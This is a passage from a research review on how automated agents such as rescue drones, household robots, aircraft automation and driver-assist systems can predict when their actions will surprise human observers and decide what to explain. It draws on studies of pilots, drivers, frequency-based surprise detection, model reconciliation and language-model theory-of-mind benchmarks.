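In a larger study, *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked airline pilots to explain automation that was working properly but seemed to misbehave. They collected 178 usable questionnaires, with each pilot reading three of five scenarios. In the easiest scenario, an aircraft turns too sharply toward the radio beam that marks the runway's center line and overshoots it, and 83% of pilots gave only correct explanations. Only 21% did so for the hardest, in which an aircraft misses the altitude limits on a correctly programmed descent.

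Mauro and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the automation resembles manual flying. A pilot flying by hand would overshoot the beam for the same reasons, so the overshoot is easy to understand. The descent depends on flight computer calculations that the crew cannot see. About half of the pilots could explain two scenarios that depended on a rule with no equivalent in manual flight, such as a built-in limit on turning just after takeoff.

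Neither flying experience nor experience with automation predicted who did better, even though the captains averaged 22.6 years of flying and the first officers 7.4. This result, from a much larger group, supports Sarter and Woods's finding. However, the questionnaire's scenarios were not matched to the type of aircraft each pilot flew, so some pilots may have been explaining an unfamiliar system.

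The crash of Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 shows how serious it can be when pilots lack a rule about how their aircraft behaves. The crew did not know that the aircraft had a system, called MCAS, that could push its nose down. Barshi, Degani and colleagues explain in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that pulling back on the control column stops the autopilot from trimming the nose down but has no such effect on MCAS. The pilots could not tell which system was acting, so they could not predict, as the designers always could, whether pulling back would help.

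MCAS activated because of false readings from a sensor. The captain countered it 21 times with a switch on the control column, then handed over to the first officer, who did not counter it enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea. MCAS was following its design, but the false readings made its action wrong, unlike the drone's turn, which was correct and only looked wrong. Knowing about MCAS may not have been enough to prevent the crash, since the crew of the second 737 MAX to crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, had supposedly learned about the system and how to disable it.

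### Drivers and partly automated cars

Drivers usually get much less training than pilots, and some do not know which features their cars have. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,487 US owners whose cars came standard with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to keep a distance from the car ahead, and lane keeping assistance, which helps with steering. Of the owners, 17.1% said their car did not have adaptive cruise control and 29.4% said it did not have lane keeping assistance. If a system they did not know about acted, these owners would lack the right explanation, as the Lion Air crew did.

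Accidents are harder to trace to gaps of this kind, because drivers may also fail to react when they are not watching the road. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US accident investigator NTSB, covers two crashes in which Fords that were steering themselves hit stationary vehicles at night at more than 70 miles per hour. Investigators concluded that the cars' collision avoidance systems probably could not have handled these situations, but they blamed one crash on distraction and overreliance, and the other on a combination of impairment, disengagement from driving and speeding. Overreliance could come from a wrong belief about what the car can do, or from habit.

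In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality* (2023), 16 people who had never used adaptive cruise control drove with it in a simulator four times, about a week apart. One group encountered only routine events, such as slow vehicles ahead. The other also encountered rare ones, such as a car straddling two lanes. The first group needed all four sessions to reach the understanding the second group had after one.

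This is the most direct evidence that people learn less about an agent from routine events alone than from a mixture of routine and rare ones. Drivers still learned something from routine driving, since both groups kept improving. The result also suggests that a few rare events can help a lot, at least when a driver meets several close together. But the groups were very small, and drivers can meet rare events far more often in a simulator than on a real road.

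More recently, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement*, trained 36 people who had never used adaptive cruise control or lane keeping. Some read owners' manuals, some studied a summary of the systems' limits on a tablet, and some practiced in a simulator with situations such as fog and faded lane markings. All of them took a quiz before training, right after it, and a third time within about a week, after driving a car with both systems for 30 to 40 minutes on real roads, mostly highways.

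Training helped a great deal. For a middle-aged woman who read the manuals, the statistical model estimates a score on multiple-choice questions of 17% before training, 66% after it, and 63% after the drive. Across the study, the change between the last two quizzes was not statistically significant, so the drive brought no measurable gain in understanding. But the drive was short, and it may have offset some forgetting during the week. No group drove without training, so the experiment cannot show what people would learn from driving alone.

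Even good training may not last. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Beggiato and others, which found that as drivers used the system, limits they never encountered tended to drop out of their mental models.

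## Predicting confusion from how rare a situation or action is

People mostly learn what they see often, so an agent can use rarity as a rough guide to what will confuse them. This requires a record of past events and perhaps some assumptions about what a typical observer knows, but not a detailed model of the person watching.

### Rare conditions

The most direct method is the frequency threshold, and Myers and Gervasio describe how to build one in their patent application. As the agent works, a separate program logs its tasks, the strategies it considered for each task, the actions it took and the reasons for them. The reasons include conditions around the agent, such as a fire, and its internal state, such as a commitment to another task. The program can build a statistical model of the agent's past behavior from the log.

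When the agent chooses a new action, the program passes the action, its context and the reasons for it to a set of classifiers, each of which detects one kind of surprise. A classifier can be a handwritten rule or a trained model, and its output can be a yes or no, a probability, or a category such as "surprising to novices". If the action seems surprising enough, the agent explains it.

Two of these classifiers rely on past frequency. One checks for a "rare occurrence", the application's term for a case where the conditions behind the action have a probability below some cutoff. The simplest estimate of that probability is n/N, where n is the number of past missions in which the conditions arose and N is the total number of missions. The other classifier checks for a historical deviation, an action that differs from what the agent did in similar situations.

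Suppose again that a fire blocks another drone's urgent evacuation in 1 mission out of 500. A log of 5,000 missions will contain about 10 such cases, so the situation's estimated frequency is 0.2%, and a cutoff of 1% will flag the drone's turn toward the fire. Those cases will also show that drones nearly always fight the fire in this situation, so the turn is not a historical deviation.

The program should count only the conditions that affected the decision. A drone's full sensor readings never repeat exactly, so every moment would look rare if they all counted. The program also has to count how often conditions occur together, instead of multiplying their separate frequencies. If fires block exits in 2% of missions and urgent evacuations occur in 2%, multiplying gives 0.04%. But fires cause urgent evacuations, so the two could easily coincide in 0.2% of missions.

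A new agent has too little history to estimate frequencies reliably. If a condition has not occurred in 100 missions, its true frequency could still be as high as 3%, so the agent cannot determine whether the condition falls below a 1% cutoff. The agent could explain everything it has not encountered before. It would then give the most explanations when it is new, which may be reasonable because its observers are also new to it.

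Myers and Gervasio do not give a cutoff or report any test of the method. They also suggest two signals that do not depend on rarity. An agent that assigns roles to a team can flag when it chooses a poorly suited team member, and an agent that learns by trial and error can flag points where a slightly different action would have led to a very different outcome.

### What a typical driver expects

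Whether an event surprises people may depend on what they have good reason to expect, as well as on how rare it is. JamBayes, a traffic forecasting service for Seattle, therefore estimated what a typical driver would expect. *Prediction, Expectation, and Surprise* (Horvitz, Apacible and colleagues, 2005) reports that more than 2,500 people used the service after the researchers made it available to Microsoft employees.

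The service covered 22 bottlenecks on the highways. Its main model used highway sensors, accident reports, weather, the calendar and major sporting events to predict when jams would form or clear. Depending on the bottleneck, 65% to 87% of its predictions for when a jam would clear were correct to within 15 minutes, as were 84% to 98% of those for when a jam would form. (A forecast of "an hour or more" counted as correct whenever the wait was longer than an hour.)

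Regular commuters would learn nothing new from many of these forecasts, since they already know that certain roads jam at rush hour. Horvitz and colleagues therefore built a second, simpler model to represent what drivers expect. It recorded how often each bottleneck was jammed in each 15-minute period of each day of the week, accounting for weather and holidays. It left out accident reports and sporting events, which drivers were less likely to know about.

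JamBayes marked a situation as surprising if its probability in this second model was 10% or less. For example, suppose a bottleneck is jammed on 4% of dry Sundays at 2 p.m. and on 93% of dry Fridays at 5 p.m. A jam at that time on Sunday would be a surprise, and so would an open road at that time on Friday, which has a probability of 7%. The service marked surprises with an exclamation point on the traffic map and could send drivers an alert.

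It also tried to predict surprises half an hour ahead. The researchers trained a model on past surprises and the information available at least 30 minutes before each one. The model found some connections that few drivers would guess. For example, at certain times of day, an accident at one bottleneck meant a 50% chance of unusually light traffic 30 minutes later at another, across Lake Washington.

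Horvitz and colleagues tested this model on data they had not used for training. When they set it to catch about half of the surprises, at many of the bottlenecks it wrongly predicted a surprise in about 5% of the cases where none followed. They did not judge it by overall accuracy, because surprises are so rare that a model that never predicts one is almost always right.

These figures measure how well one model predicted another model's output. The researchers did not report asking drivers whether the marked situations surprised them, so the 10% cutoff is only a guess about human expectations. They suggested letting drivers set their own cutoff or choose among several models of expectations. A sports fan, for instance, could choose a model that included game days.

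A rescue fleet could use the same approach by estimating how likely an action is given only what the supervisor can see. With the figures used earlier, a drone with passengers turns toward a fire in about 0.2% of missions, so a supervisor who can see only the passengers should find the turn surprising. If the supervisor's map also shows the blocked exit, the probability rises to about 90% and the agent would not explain the turn, even though a supervisor who doesn't know the rule about blocked exits would still be confused. The method assumes people know how the conditions they see affect what happens, which is more plausible for commuters in rush hour than for supervisors in rare emergencies.

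### Expected next actions

Wang and colleagues propose a simpler rule that needs no probabilities. For each action, the robot stores a set of actions that the user would expect to follow it. If the next action is not in the set, the robot explains it and adds it to the set. The next time the same two actions occur in that order, the robot gives no explanation.

The table applies this to the robot that opens the dishwasher before collecting the cups, with a plausible starting set for each step. The user's order counts as the step before the robot's first action, because the published algorithm compares only neighboring actions within a plan and would otherwise never check the first one.

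| Previous step | Expected next | Robot's next action | First time | Second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the robot to load the cups | Drive to the table | Drive to the dishwasher | Explanation | None |
| Drive to the dishwasher | Open the door | Open the door | None | None |
| Open the door | Drive to the table | Drive to the table | None | None |
| Drive to the table | Pick up the cups | Pick up the cups | None | None |

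If all the sets started empty, the robot would explain all four actions the first time, including picking up the cups. Wang and colleagues suggest avoiding this by filling the sets in advance with actions that often occur together or belong to the task.

The rule does not depend on the reason for an action. The robot drove to the dishwasher first because the door was closed. If a bug later makes it do the same when the door is already open, the action will count as expected under the rule and the robot will not explain it. Similarly, once the drone had explained one turn toward a fire, it would not explain any later turn that followed the same action, whatever the cause.

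The published algorithm also updates the sets when the robot adopts a plan, before carrying it out. If the robot then abandons the plan, it will treat the action as familiar even though nobody has seen it. Wang and colleagues' prototype relies on a predefined list of expected behaviors, and they did not test the rule with users.

### Hits, false alarms and misses

The next table uses invented frequencies to show how a 1% threshold could succeed or fail at predicting when one supervisor of the rescue fleet will be confused.

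| Drone's action | Share of missions | Flagged? | What the supervisor knows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fights a fire with passengers on board to clear an exit | 0.2% | Yes | Has never seen this and does not know the rule | Hit |
| Swerves around a falling tree | 0.1% | Yes | Can see the tree | False alarm |
| Hovers for two minutes before landing at night | 20% | No | Has only worked day shifts | Miss |

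A different cutoff would not solve the problem. The swerve is rarer than the firefighting, so any cutoff that flags the firefighting also flags the swerve. The cutoff would have to be above 20% to flag the night landing, and the drone would then explain many things the supervisor already understands.

False alarms can outnumber hits, because people want explanations for only a small share of what software does. Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012), in *Are explanations always important?*, asked 14 people to keep a two-week diary about intelligent software they used in daily life. The participants wanted an explanation in only 7% of their entries. Suppose 7% of an agent's actions need explaining, and its detector performs as well as the JamBayes surprise forecasts, catching half of those actions with a 5% false positive rate. Out of 1,000 actions, the agent would explain 35 that needed it and about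 47 that did not.

One way to reduce false alarms is to measure how much an event changes the observer's predictions, rather than how unlikely the event was. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, by researchers at the self-driving car company Waymo, gives the example of a car driving down a highway with its turn signal on. The car may change lanes, or the driver may have forgotten to turn the signal off. Neither would surprise anyone, because people already expect both possibilities. But if the car suddenly brakes for a pedestrian that the driver behind has not seen, that driver's predictions change sharply.

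The researchers designed a measure, called antithesis surprise, that responds when an outcome that had seemed unlikely becomes more likely. This could handle the falling tree well, because a supervisor who has seen the tree already expects the drone to swerve, so the swerve barely changes their expectations. However, the program would need a model whose predictions roughly match the supervisor's. Waymo could train one on recordings of real traffic, but few other fields have as much data about what usually happens.

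Misses also occur when an agent does nothing. *From Facts to Foils* (2025), which deals with smart homes, treats the absence of an event the user expected as a separate kind of confusing situation. The laundry robot that stayed still because of the rain forecast is an example. A rule that runs only when the agent acts cannot detect such cases. The log that Myers and Gervasio describe could help, since it includes tasks the agent dropped and strategies it rejected.

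### Grouping situations before counting

How often something happens depends on how broadly we describe it. Drones in the rescue fleet fight fires every day, so a program that counts only "fights a fire" will not flag the drone in the example as unusual. If it counts "fights a fire with passengers on board", the action is rare. If it also includes the wind speed and the number of passengers, almost every action will be the first of its kind and trigger an alert.

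Actions need grouping too. In one of Myers and Gervasio's examples, a self-driving vehicle takes a different route than usual because of a traffic accident. This is a deviation if the program compares routes, but not at a more general level, because the vehicle has chosen the fastest route, as it always does. A passenger watching the road will probably notice the change, but one who knows how the vehicle chooses routes may not be surprised by it.

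*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), another study from SRI, shows grouping in practice. Computer players learned a version of the video game Frogger, in which frogs cross a road and a river. The researchers described each situation only by what the player could perceive in four directions, with six possibilities for each, such as a car, a log or water. This reduced the possible positions of cars and logs to at most 1,296 situations. A program then counted how often each situation occurred and identified the most and least frequent.

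Such coarse categories make counting easy, but they can leave out differences that matter to an observer. For example, the description did not record a car's speed, although cars sped up at each level.

The researchers also showed people short clips of three players with different abilities. They compared the 77 usable sets of answers with the players' actual performance, on a scale from 0 (perfect match) to 1 (greatest possible difference). People who saw only rare situations badly misjudged how far the players could get relative to one another (0.92). People who saw only common situations did very well on this question but misjudged how much help the players needed (0.73). People who saw a mixture scored 0.06 on both questions. Rare situations alone are therefore a poor guide to an agent, although a supervisor who also watches routine work already sees something like the mixture.

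When an agent's exact situations hardly ever repeat, a program can estimate familiarity without counting. *IxDRL* (2023), a toolkit for analyzing agents that learn by trial and error, judges how familiar a situation is from how much several models' predictions about it differ. This measures familiarity to the agent, which may have little to do with what an observer has seen.

### Whose experience to count

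The night landing in the table is a miss because the program counted the fleet's experience and not the supervisor's. The same problem can arise even when a condition occurs in the same percentage of missions for both. Suppose a fleet flies 50 missions a day and a condition arises in 1 mission out of 500, or 0.2%. The fleet will meet it about 36 times a year, but a supervisor who watches five missions a day will see it only three or four times. The number of times the supervisor has seen the condition is probably a better predictor of confusion than the percentage.

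An agent's log may include events that no observer could have seen. In the Frogger study, the researchers deliberately counted situations from 2,000 training games as well as 2,000 games played after training, to capture what the players found hard to learn. But if a drone had practiced clearing blocked exits thousands of times in a simulator, counting that practice would make the situation look routine even if observers had never seen it.

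A simple solution is to keep a separate count for each observer, as Wang and colleagues suggest doing with their sets of expected actions. For example, the person who ordered the robot to clean the kitchen knows why it is going there, but someone else in the house may not. The agent would have to know who was watching and when, but not what they believed. It would still make mistakes about people who had learned a rule in training, or who were looking away when the action happened.

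### Why one explanation may not make an action familiar

The expected-successor rule assumes that people understand and remember an explanation after hearing it once. For rare events, this is doubtful. Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025), in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, instead assume that people gradually forget what a robot has told them. They estimate the probability that someone still remembers an idea as

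P = e^(−λt)

where t is the time since the robot last explained it and λ sets the speed of forgetting, which designers can adjust for different types of users.

If a supervisor has a 90% chance of remembering an explanation after a week, the formula gives a 64% chance after 30 days and 47% after 50. When a condition comes up every 50 days on average, the supervisor will often have forgotten the explanation by the next time. Gebellí and colleagues tested their system only on simulated conversations, which can show that it adjusts the length of its explanations but not that real people forget at this rate.

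Remembering an explanation may not be enough either, because people can fail to use what they know, as some pilots did in the aborted takeoff test. A supervisor who remembers why one drone fought a fire may fail to recognize a similar case with a different kind of obstacle.

An agent can allow for this by shortening its explanations gradually instead of stopping after the first. *SmartEx* (2024) describes a system for smart buildings that could, for example, explain why a television muted itself during a nearby meeting. The system can give a full explanation the first time and a shorter one the second. It gives the simplest version only to users who have encountered the situation more than twice in the past three months, so someone who encounters it every 50 days would never receive that version.

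Some evidence suggests that a single full explanation can be enough when the repeats come soon afterward. In *User Study Exploring the Role of Explanation of Failures by Robots* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023), people helped a robot stock a shelf over four rounds. The robot failed with nine of the 16 objects, for example because an object was too heavy or did not fit its gripper, and needed the person's help. Some participants heard the same level of explanation in every round. For others, the explanations became shorter each round. For the rest, the robot gave a full explanation in the first round and afterward only shook its head or briefly stated the problem and what to do.

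*Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) reports that when it was fairly clear how to fix a failure, the level of explanation made no difference to how well the 55 participants helped or how satisfied they were. The level did matter when participants needed to know the cause. The researchers concluded that for complex failures that a full explanation could resolve, robots could reduce the explanations over time to avoid repetition and save time. But all four rounds took place in one session, and each failure gave the participant something to do. A supervisor who reads one message about a blocked exit and sees the next case months later has much less to help them remember the message.

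## Predicting confusion from what a particular person knows

Even an agent that counts events separately for each observer will misjudge people who learned a rule in training. To predict what will confuse a particular person, the agent needs more evidence about that person, such as what they could see, what they asked for, what it has already told them and how they react.

### Uncommon ground

*Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a household robot keep this kind of record about its owner. The paper uses *uncommon ground* to mean the facts and rules that the robot and the owner do not share. If an action surprises the owner, the reason must lie in the uncommon ground, because a person who reasoned from the same facts and rules would have made the same choice.

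In their example, a robot has helped its owner bake a birthday cake. The icing has to stay cool until the party that evening, but the cake is too big for the fridge. It is cool outside, so the robot puts the cake on the patio table. The owner asks why. "It needs to stay cool" would be true but useless, because the owner already knows that and expected the cake to be somewhere else.

The owner may not know that the cake is too big for the fridge. Or they may know this but not realize that the patio is cold, perhaps because the previous days were much warmer. Or they may know both but think that food does not belong outdoors, in which case they will want to correct the robot.

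To choose between these possibilities, the robot ranks each item it used in its decision by how much evidence it has that the owner knows or accepts that item. Spillner and colleagues show the amount of evidence as zero to three stars.

| What the robot used | Evidence that the owner shares it | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| The cake is for later | The owner said so | 3 |
| The temperature in the kitchen | The owner has been in the kitchen | 2 |
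| Very big items do not fit in the fridge | The robot has stored food elsewhere for this reason, and the owner did not object | 1 |
| The patio is cold today | None | 0 |

The robot explains its choice with the item with the least support, so it tells the owner that the patio is cold today. This is the right explanation here because the owner thought the hallway was just as cool. A robot that always gave the most specific rule behind its decision would have said that the cake does not fit in the fridge, which this owner already knew. For an owner who had just come in from the patio but had never dealt with such a large cake, the ranking and the explanation could both be different.

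The ranking would also help when a supervisor can see the blocked exit on a map but has never watched a drone clear one. The drone would state the rule it follows for blocked exits, because it has evidence that the supervisor knows the exit is blocked but no evidence that they know the rule.

Spillner and colleagues did not test the proposal with users. They acknowledge that several items may have no support at all, which would be common with a new owner, about whom the robot has almost no information. They use the ranking only to decide what to say after the owner asks. An agent could also use it to decide when to offer an explanation unasked, by explaining any action that depends on an unsupported item, but it would then explain a great deal in its first weeks. The method also needs an agent whose decisions follow from facts and rules it can list.

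### Predicting the operator's own choice

Another approach is to predict what the person would have done in the agent's place. *Cognitive Models Predicting Surprise in Robot Operators*, by Reitter, Xu and colleagues, describes a robot that compares its route with the one its remote operator would probably have chosen. A cognitive model, a program that simulates how people think through a task, predicts the operator's route. From each position, the model picks the straight line that brings the robot closer to its goal, repeating this until the robot arrives or has to turn back. If the robot's own planner chooses a different path, the robot explains why, for example by reporting that it saw a table and some broken glass and went around them.

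The cognitive model came from earlier work, in which researchers compared it with routes people set while controlling 4, 8 or 12 simulated rescue robots. For the new experiment, Reitter and colleagues planned to compare four conditions: no explanations, explanations on request, constant detailed explanations, and explanations only when the model predicted surprise. Participants would also have a second task that made them look away from the robot. The researchers expected people to do best at both tasks when the robot explained selectively. The experiment was still running when they described it, so they reported no results.

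Unlike a table of past frequencies, this method can predict surprise in a situation that has never occurred. But the model describes how operators plan in general, and to fit one operator, it must include only what that operator can see. If the model includes broken glass that the operator's map does not show, it may predict the robot's detour. The robot would then give no explanation, although the operator would see it swerve around a patch of floor that looks empty on the map.

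Routes are also fairly easy to predict. To anticipate confusion about the firefighting drone, researchers would need a model of how a supervisor weighs one rescue against another.

### Asking questions when the person's model is unknown

*Model reconciliation* means explaining a plan by correcting the parts of a person's mental model that make the plan look wrong. Most methods before *On Model Reconciliation* (Ho and Tran, 2022) assumed that the agent knew this mental model. In that paper, the agent can start without a model of the person, and the two exchange proposals until their differences become clear.

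In one example, block A is on top of block B, and the goal is to have B on top of A. The robot proposes four steps: lift A off B, put A down, pick up B and place it on A. The human thinks one step is enough, because they believe a block can go on top of another as long as the top of the lower one is clear. The robot infers that the human does not know that the robot must hold a block before placing it, and explains this. The human then suggests picking up B and placing it on A. The robot replies that it cannot pick up B while something is on top of it, and the human agrees to the original plan.

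Besides offering a shorter plan, the human can accept the proposal, say they already knew part of a correction, or identify a step that seems impossible and explain why. The robot always tries the smallest corrections first.

The exchange can miss mistakes that don't affect the current problem. In the example, the human also has a mistaken idea about lifting one block off another, but it makes no difference here, so neither side notices it until they tackle a different arrangement of blocks. Similarly, the gaps in pilots' knowledge went unnoticed during routine flying.

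Ho and Tran tested the method on 12 standard planning problems, altering the human's model in six ways, such as deleting a requirement from every action. The two sides agreed after one to seven rounds, and the method found the same corrections as systems that had the human's model from the start. But it could be very slow. One problem took more than an hour, nearly all of it spent planning, while two systems that already had the human's model took 23 seconds and about five minutes.

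A second program played the human in these tests. It answered honestly, worked out the best plan from its beliefs and described that plan in the robot's vocabulary. A supervisor watching a drone turn toward a fire could probably say where they expected it to go, but in an emergency there may not be time for several rounds of questions. The method would be more practical after the mission, when the drone could use the answers to predict what will confuse the supervisor next time.

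### Inferring the difference from a question

A person's question often reveals what they believe. Someone who asks a robot why it cannot pick up the green cup evidently thinks the robot knows about the cup. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) use such questions to find where the user's beliefs differ from the robot's, without a full model of the user. Their robot is an arm mounted on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments.

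A language model picks out the action and the object in the user's question, then searches the robot's records in a fixed order:

1. It checks whether the robot knows this kind of object at all. If the user asks about a toy pineapple and the robot has no entry for one, the robot says so.
2. It checks whether the action is in fact possible. If it is, the robot tells the user that it can go ahead.
3. It checks whether the robot has detected the object in the room.
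4. It checks whether something is blocking the action. To pour from a bottle, for instance, the robot must already be holding it. If nothing is blocking the action, the robot concludes that it has never learned how to do it.

The user can also object to the explanation. If the robot says it believes the microwave is closed and the user replies that it is open, the robot changes its record. This matters because the robot is wrong in many of these cases.

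Besch and colleagues ran 40 test cases three times each in simulation. The robot gave a correct explanation every time when the problem was an undetected object, and 78.8% of the time when something was blocking the action. Many of the mistakes came from odd names in the robot's records. A kitchen cabinet, for example, had the name of an Ikea product, which the language model sometimes took to mean a bag. Adding a dictionary of such names raised accuracy to 92.4%. The robot's suggestions for fixing a detection problem, such as moving the wheelchair for a better view, were right 78.1% of the time. A model that had the camera image but not the robot's records did much worse on all three tests.

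These figures measure whether the answers were correct, and no user study tested whether people found them helpful. The method also depends on questions about why the robot cannot do something, which name the action the user expected. "Why did you put the cake outside?" leaves out where the owner expected the cake to be, and "Why are you flying toward the fire?" leaves out what the person expected the drone to do.

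### Signs of confusion

People do not always ask when they are confused. Stange and Kopp's *Towards Robots That Meet Users' Need for Explanation* describes a study in which most participants were hesitant to ask a robot to explain its behavior, even though the researchers had told them to. An agent therefore cannot take silence as a sign of understanding. This also weakens the one-star evidence in the cake example, since an owner who did not object to the robot's choice may have been puzzled by it or never noticed it.

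A robot could instead watch for visible confusion. Stange and Kopp call for better face perception and speech recognition, but they do not report testing a robot that detects confusion from a person's face or behavior. Even a reliable detector would react only after the person was confused, and it would not identify which fact or rule they were missing. The robot would still need something like Spillner and colleagues' ranking to decide what to say.

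In their online study, 97 people watched videos of six surprising robot behaviors with spoken explanations. The explanations made every behavior easier to understand except the one that was already clearest. They also made three of the four undesirable behaviors seem significantly more desirable, but had no significant effect on how people rated the desirable ones. These results suggest that a robot that can't tell who is confused could at least prioritize explaining actions that look both surprising and undesirable.

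### Language models and the curse of knowledge

To predict what someone expects, an agent has to set aside what it knows that they don't. People find this difficult too, and tend to overestimate how much others know of what they know themselves. Psychologists call this the *curse of knowledge*, and Birch and Bloom studied it in 2007 in people reasoning about someone else's false beliefs. The engineers who decide which actions a drone should explain may make the same mistake, because the rule about blocked exits seems obvious to them.

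Language models can often say what another person knows but fail to use this when they predict what the person will do. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024, since updated with newer models) tests this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The models had to say whether Mary knows about the mold, whether she will pay for the can or report the mold, and whether it was reasonable of her to pay. Random guessing would score 50% on each question.

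| Model | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

To anticipate surprise, an agent needs the second kind of answer, because it has to work out what the observer expects to happen. When Gu and colleagues reminded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer to the first question, its score rose to 96.9% on the second question and 84.1% on the third. GPT-4o also improved, but reached only 42.2% on the third.

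*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models act on what their partners know. AI agents worked together in a simulated house, where each had private information and could send only a few messages. On the hard tasks, none of the seven models succeeded in all three attempts at any task, although they answered an average of 45% of questions about their partners' knowledge correctly. In seven of the 40 failures examined in detail, an agent had information that its partner needed but shared it only after the partner had acted on a wrong guess. Similarly, a drone might explain its turn only after its supervisor has recalled it.

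The hard tasks exaggerate the gap because the researchers generated them largely from examples that earlier models had failed. On the standard tasks, the two best models did better at the tasks (42.5% and 39.2%) than at the questions (27.5% for both). The partners were other AI agents, so the results may not apply to human observers.

Newer models do better in some settings. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) had models play characters who could not hear or understand part of a conversation. For example, a character who speaks no Spanish might overhear two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse, and a companion then asks what they said. Each scene had a second version with a different secret, which let Zhang subtract lucky guesses.

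After this correction, 11 openly available models used the secret in 67% of cases when the character could not understand the speech, and in 72% when the character could not hear it. When asked directly, most of the models correctly stated what the character could perceive. One character replied, "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

Five of the six proprietary models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, rarely made this mistake. The exception, Claude Sonnet 5.5, used the secret in up to 36% of cases. The error rate could also depend on how the researcher laid out the scene. For example, changing the format raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate from zero to 21%.

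The most reliable remedy was to remove the secret from the model's input and leave only what the character could observe. Across four kinds of hidden information, this cut the average for the 11 open models from 61% to zero, and the characters could still report everything they were entitled to know. A drone could use the same method by giving a language model only what is on the supervisor's screen and asking it what the drone will do next. If the prediction is wrong, the drone would explain its action. Zhang tested fictional characters, so this use is untested. The method also removes only hidden facts, so a model that sees the blocked exit may still guess the rule about clearing it, even though the supervisor would not.

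### Accuracy, data and privacy

Records of ordinary conversation are a weak guide to what someone knows. In *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026) gave language models a company's Slack messages and asked them to estimate how well employees knew various subjects. The best of seven models differed from the employees' own ratings by an average of 21 points out of 100. If those ratings were spread evenly across the scale, always guessing 50 would give an average error of 25.

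The 27 employees had written between 3 and 10,819 messages each, but the estimates were only slightly better for those who had written more. The employees' self-ratings are also a doubtful standard for judging the estimates, since some of the pilots in Sarter and Woods's study were unaware of gaps in their own knowledge. Part of the error may therefore come from the self-ratings rather than the models.

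An agent's record of its own explanations is more specific, but people do not always absorb what they hear. *KnowSim* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated user that learns a concept only if it already understands the ideas the concept depends on, and learns less when it gets too much at once. In comparisons of AI assistants and ways of explaining, where people's results showed a clear difference, the same option did better in the simulation 73–74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This supports the model for groups of novices or experts, but does not show that it can track what one person knows.

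The simulated users in *KnowSim* also never forget anything during a conversation. One of the methods in *RecQuest* (2025) estimates how much people know about a subject from their conversations with a recommendation system, and its estimate can rise but never fall. Ignoring forgetting is reasonable for a single conversation, but a record kept for months would have to allow for it, as Gebellí and colleagues do.

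A useful record of what a person knows could be small. In *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 did as well on a test of users' preferences with the most relevant 5% of their history as with all of it. A rescue fleet might only need to store which rules each supervisor has seen in action and which explanations they have read. The cake robot needs a more intrusive record that includes which rooms its owner has been in.

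Shortening a record can create a privacy problem. When users had asked the assistant to forget a preference, the shortened records often kept the preference but dropped the request. Accuracy in these cases fell by 17 points with selected excerpts and by 33 points with summaries.

People may accept a personal model more readily than designers fear, depending on who uses it. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences that a language model had drawn from their own conversations. The users reacted with more curiosity than distress, although most found at least one inference uncomfortable, often because it misrepresented them. They were generally comfortable with the chatbot's provider using the inferences, but less so with advertisers or outside apps using them.

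The study did not cover employers. A list of rules that a supervisor does not seem to know would help a drone choose its explanations, but a manager could also use it to judge the supervisor's competence. Supervisors who expect this may become even more reluctant to ask the drone what it is doing.

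## What an explanation of an unusual action has to contain

In model reconciliation, an agent that expects its action to confuse someone gives them the smallest set of corrections that makes the action look like the best choice. If the agent listed everything it knows, the person would already know much of it and would have to pick out the part that matters.

### The smallest sufficient correction

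Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, set out the idea formally. They start with two models. R is the agent's own model, which covers the situation, the goal, and the requirements, effects and cost of each action. H is the person's version of the same model, which may contain mistakes and gaps. C(π, M) is the cost of a plan π according to a model M, and C\*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The agent chooses a plan that is cheapest in its own model:

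C(π, R) = C\*(R)

The plan looks wrong to a person who can think of a cheaper one, which means that C(π, H) is greater than C\*(H). An explanation E is a set of corrections to H, all of them taken from R. It is *complete* if the person can no longer think of anything better once they have accepted it:

C(π, H + E) = C\*(H + E)

A minimal explanation is the shortest complete one. A program can find it by testing corrections one at a time, then in pairs, then in larger sets, until the agent's plan is optimal in the corrected model. This can be slow because twenty differences between the models give about a million combinations, and the program has to solve a planning problem to check each one.

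The method also assumes that the agent knows H, which Besch and colleagues consider unrealistic for a household robot.

### The drone as a planning problem

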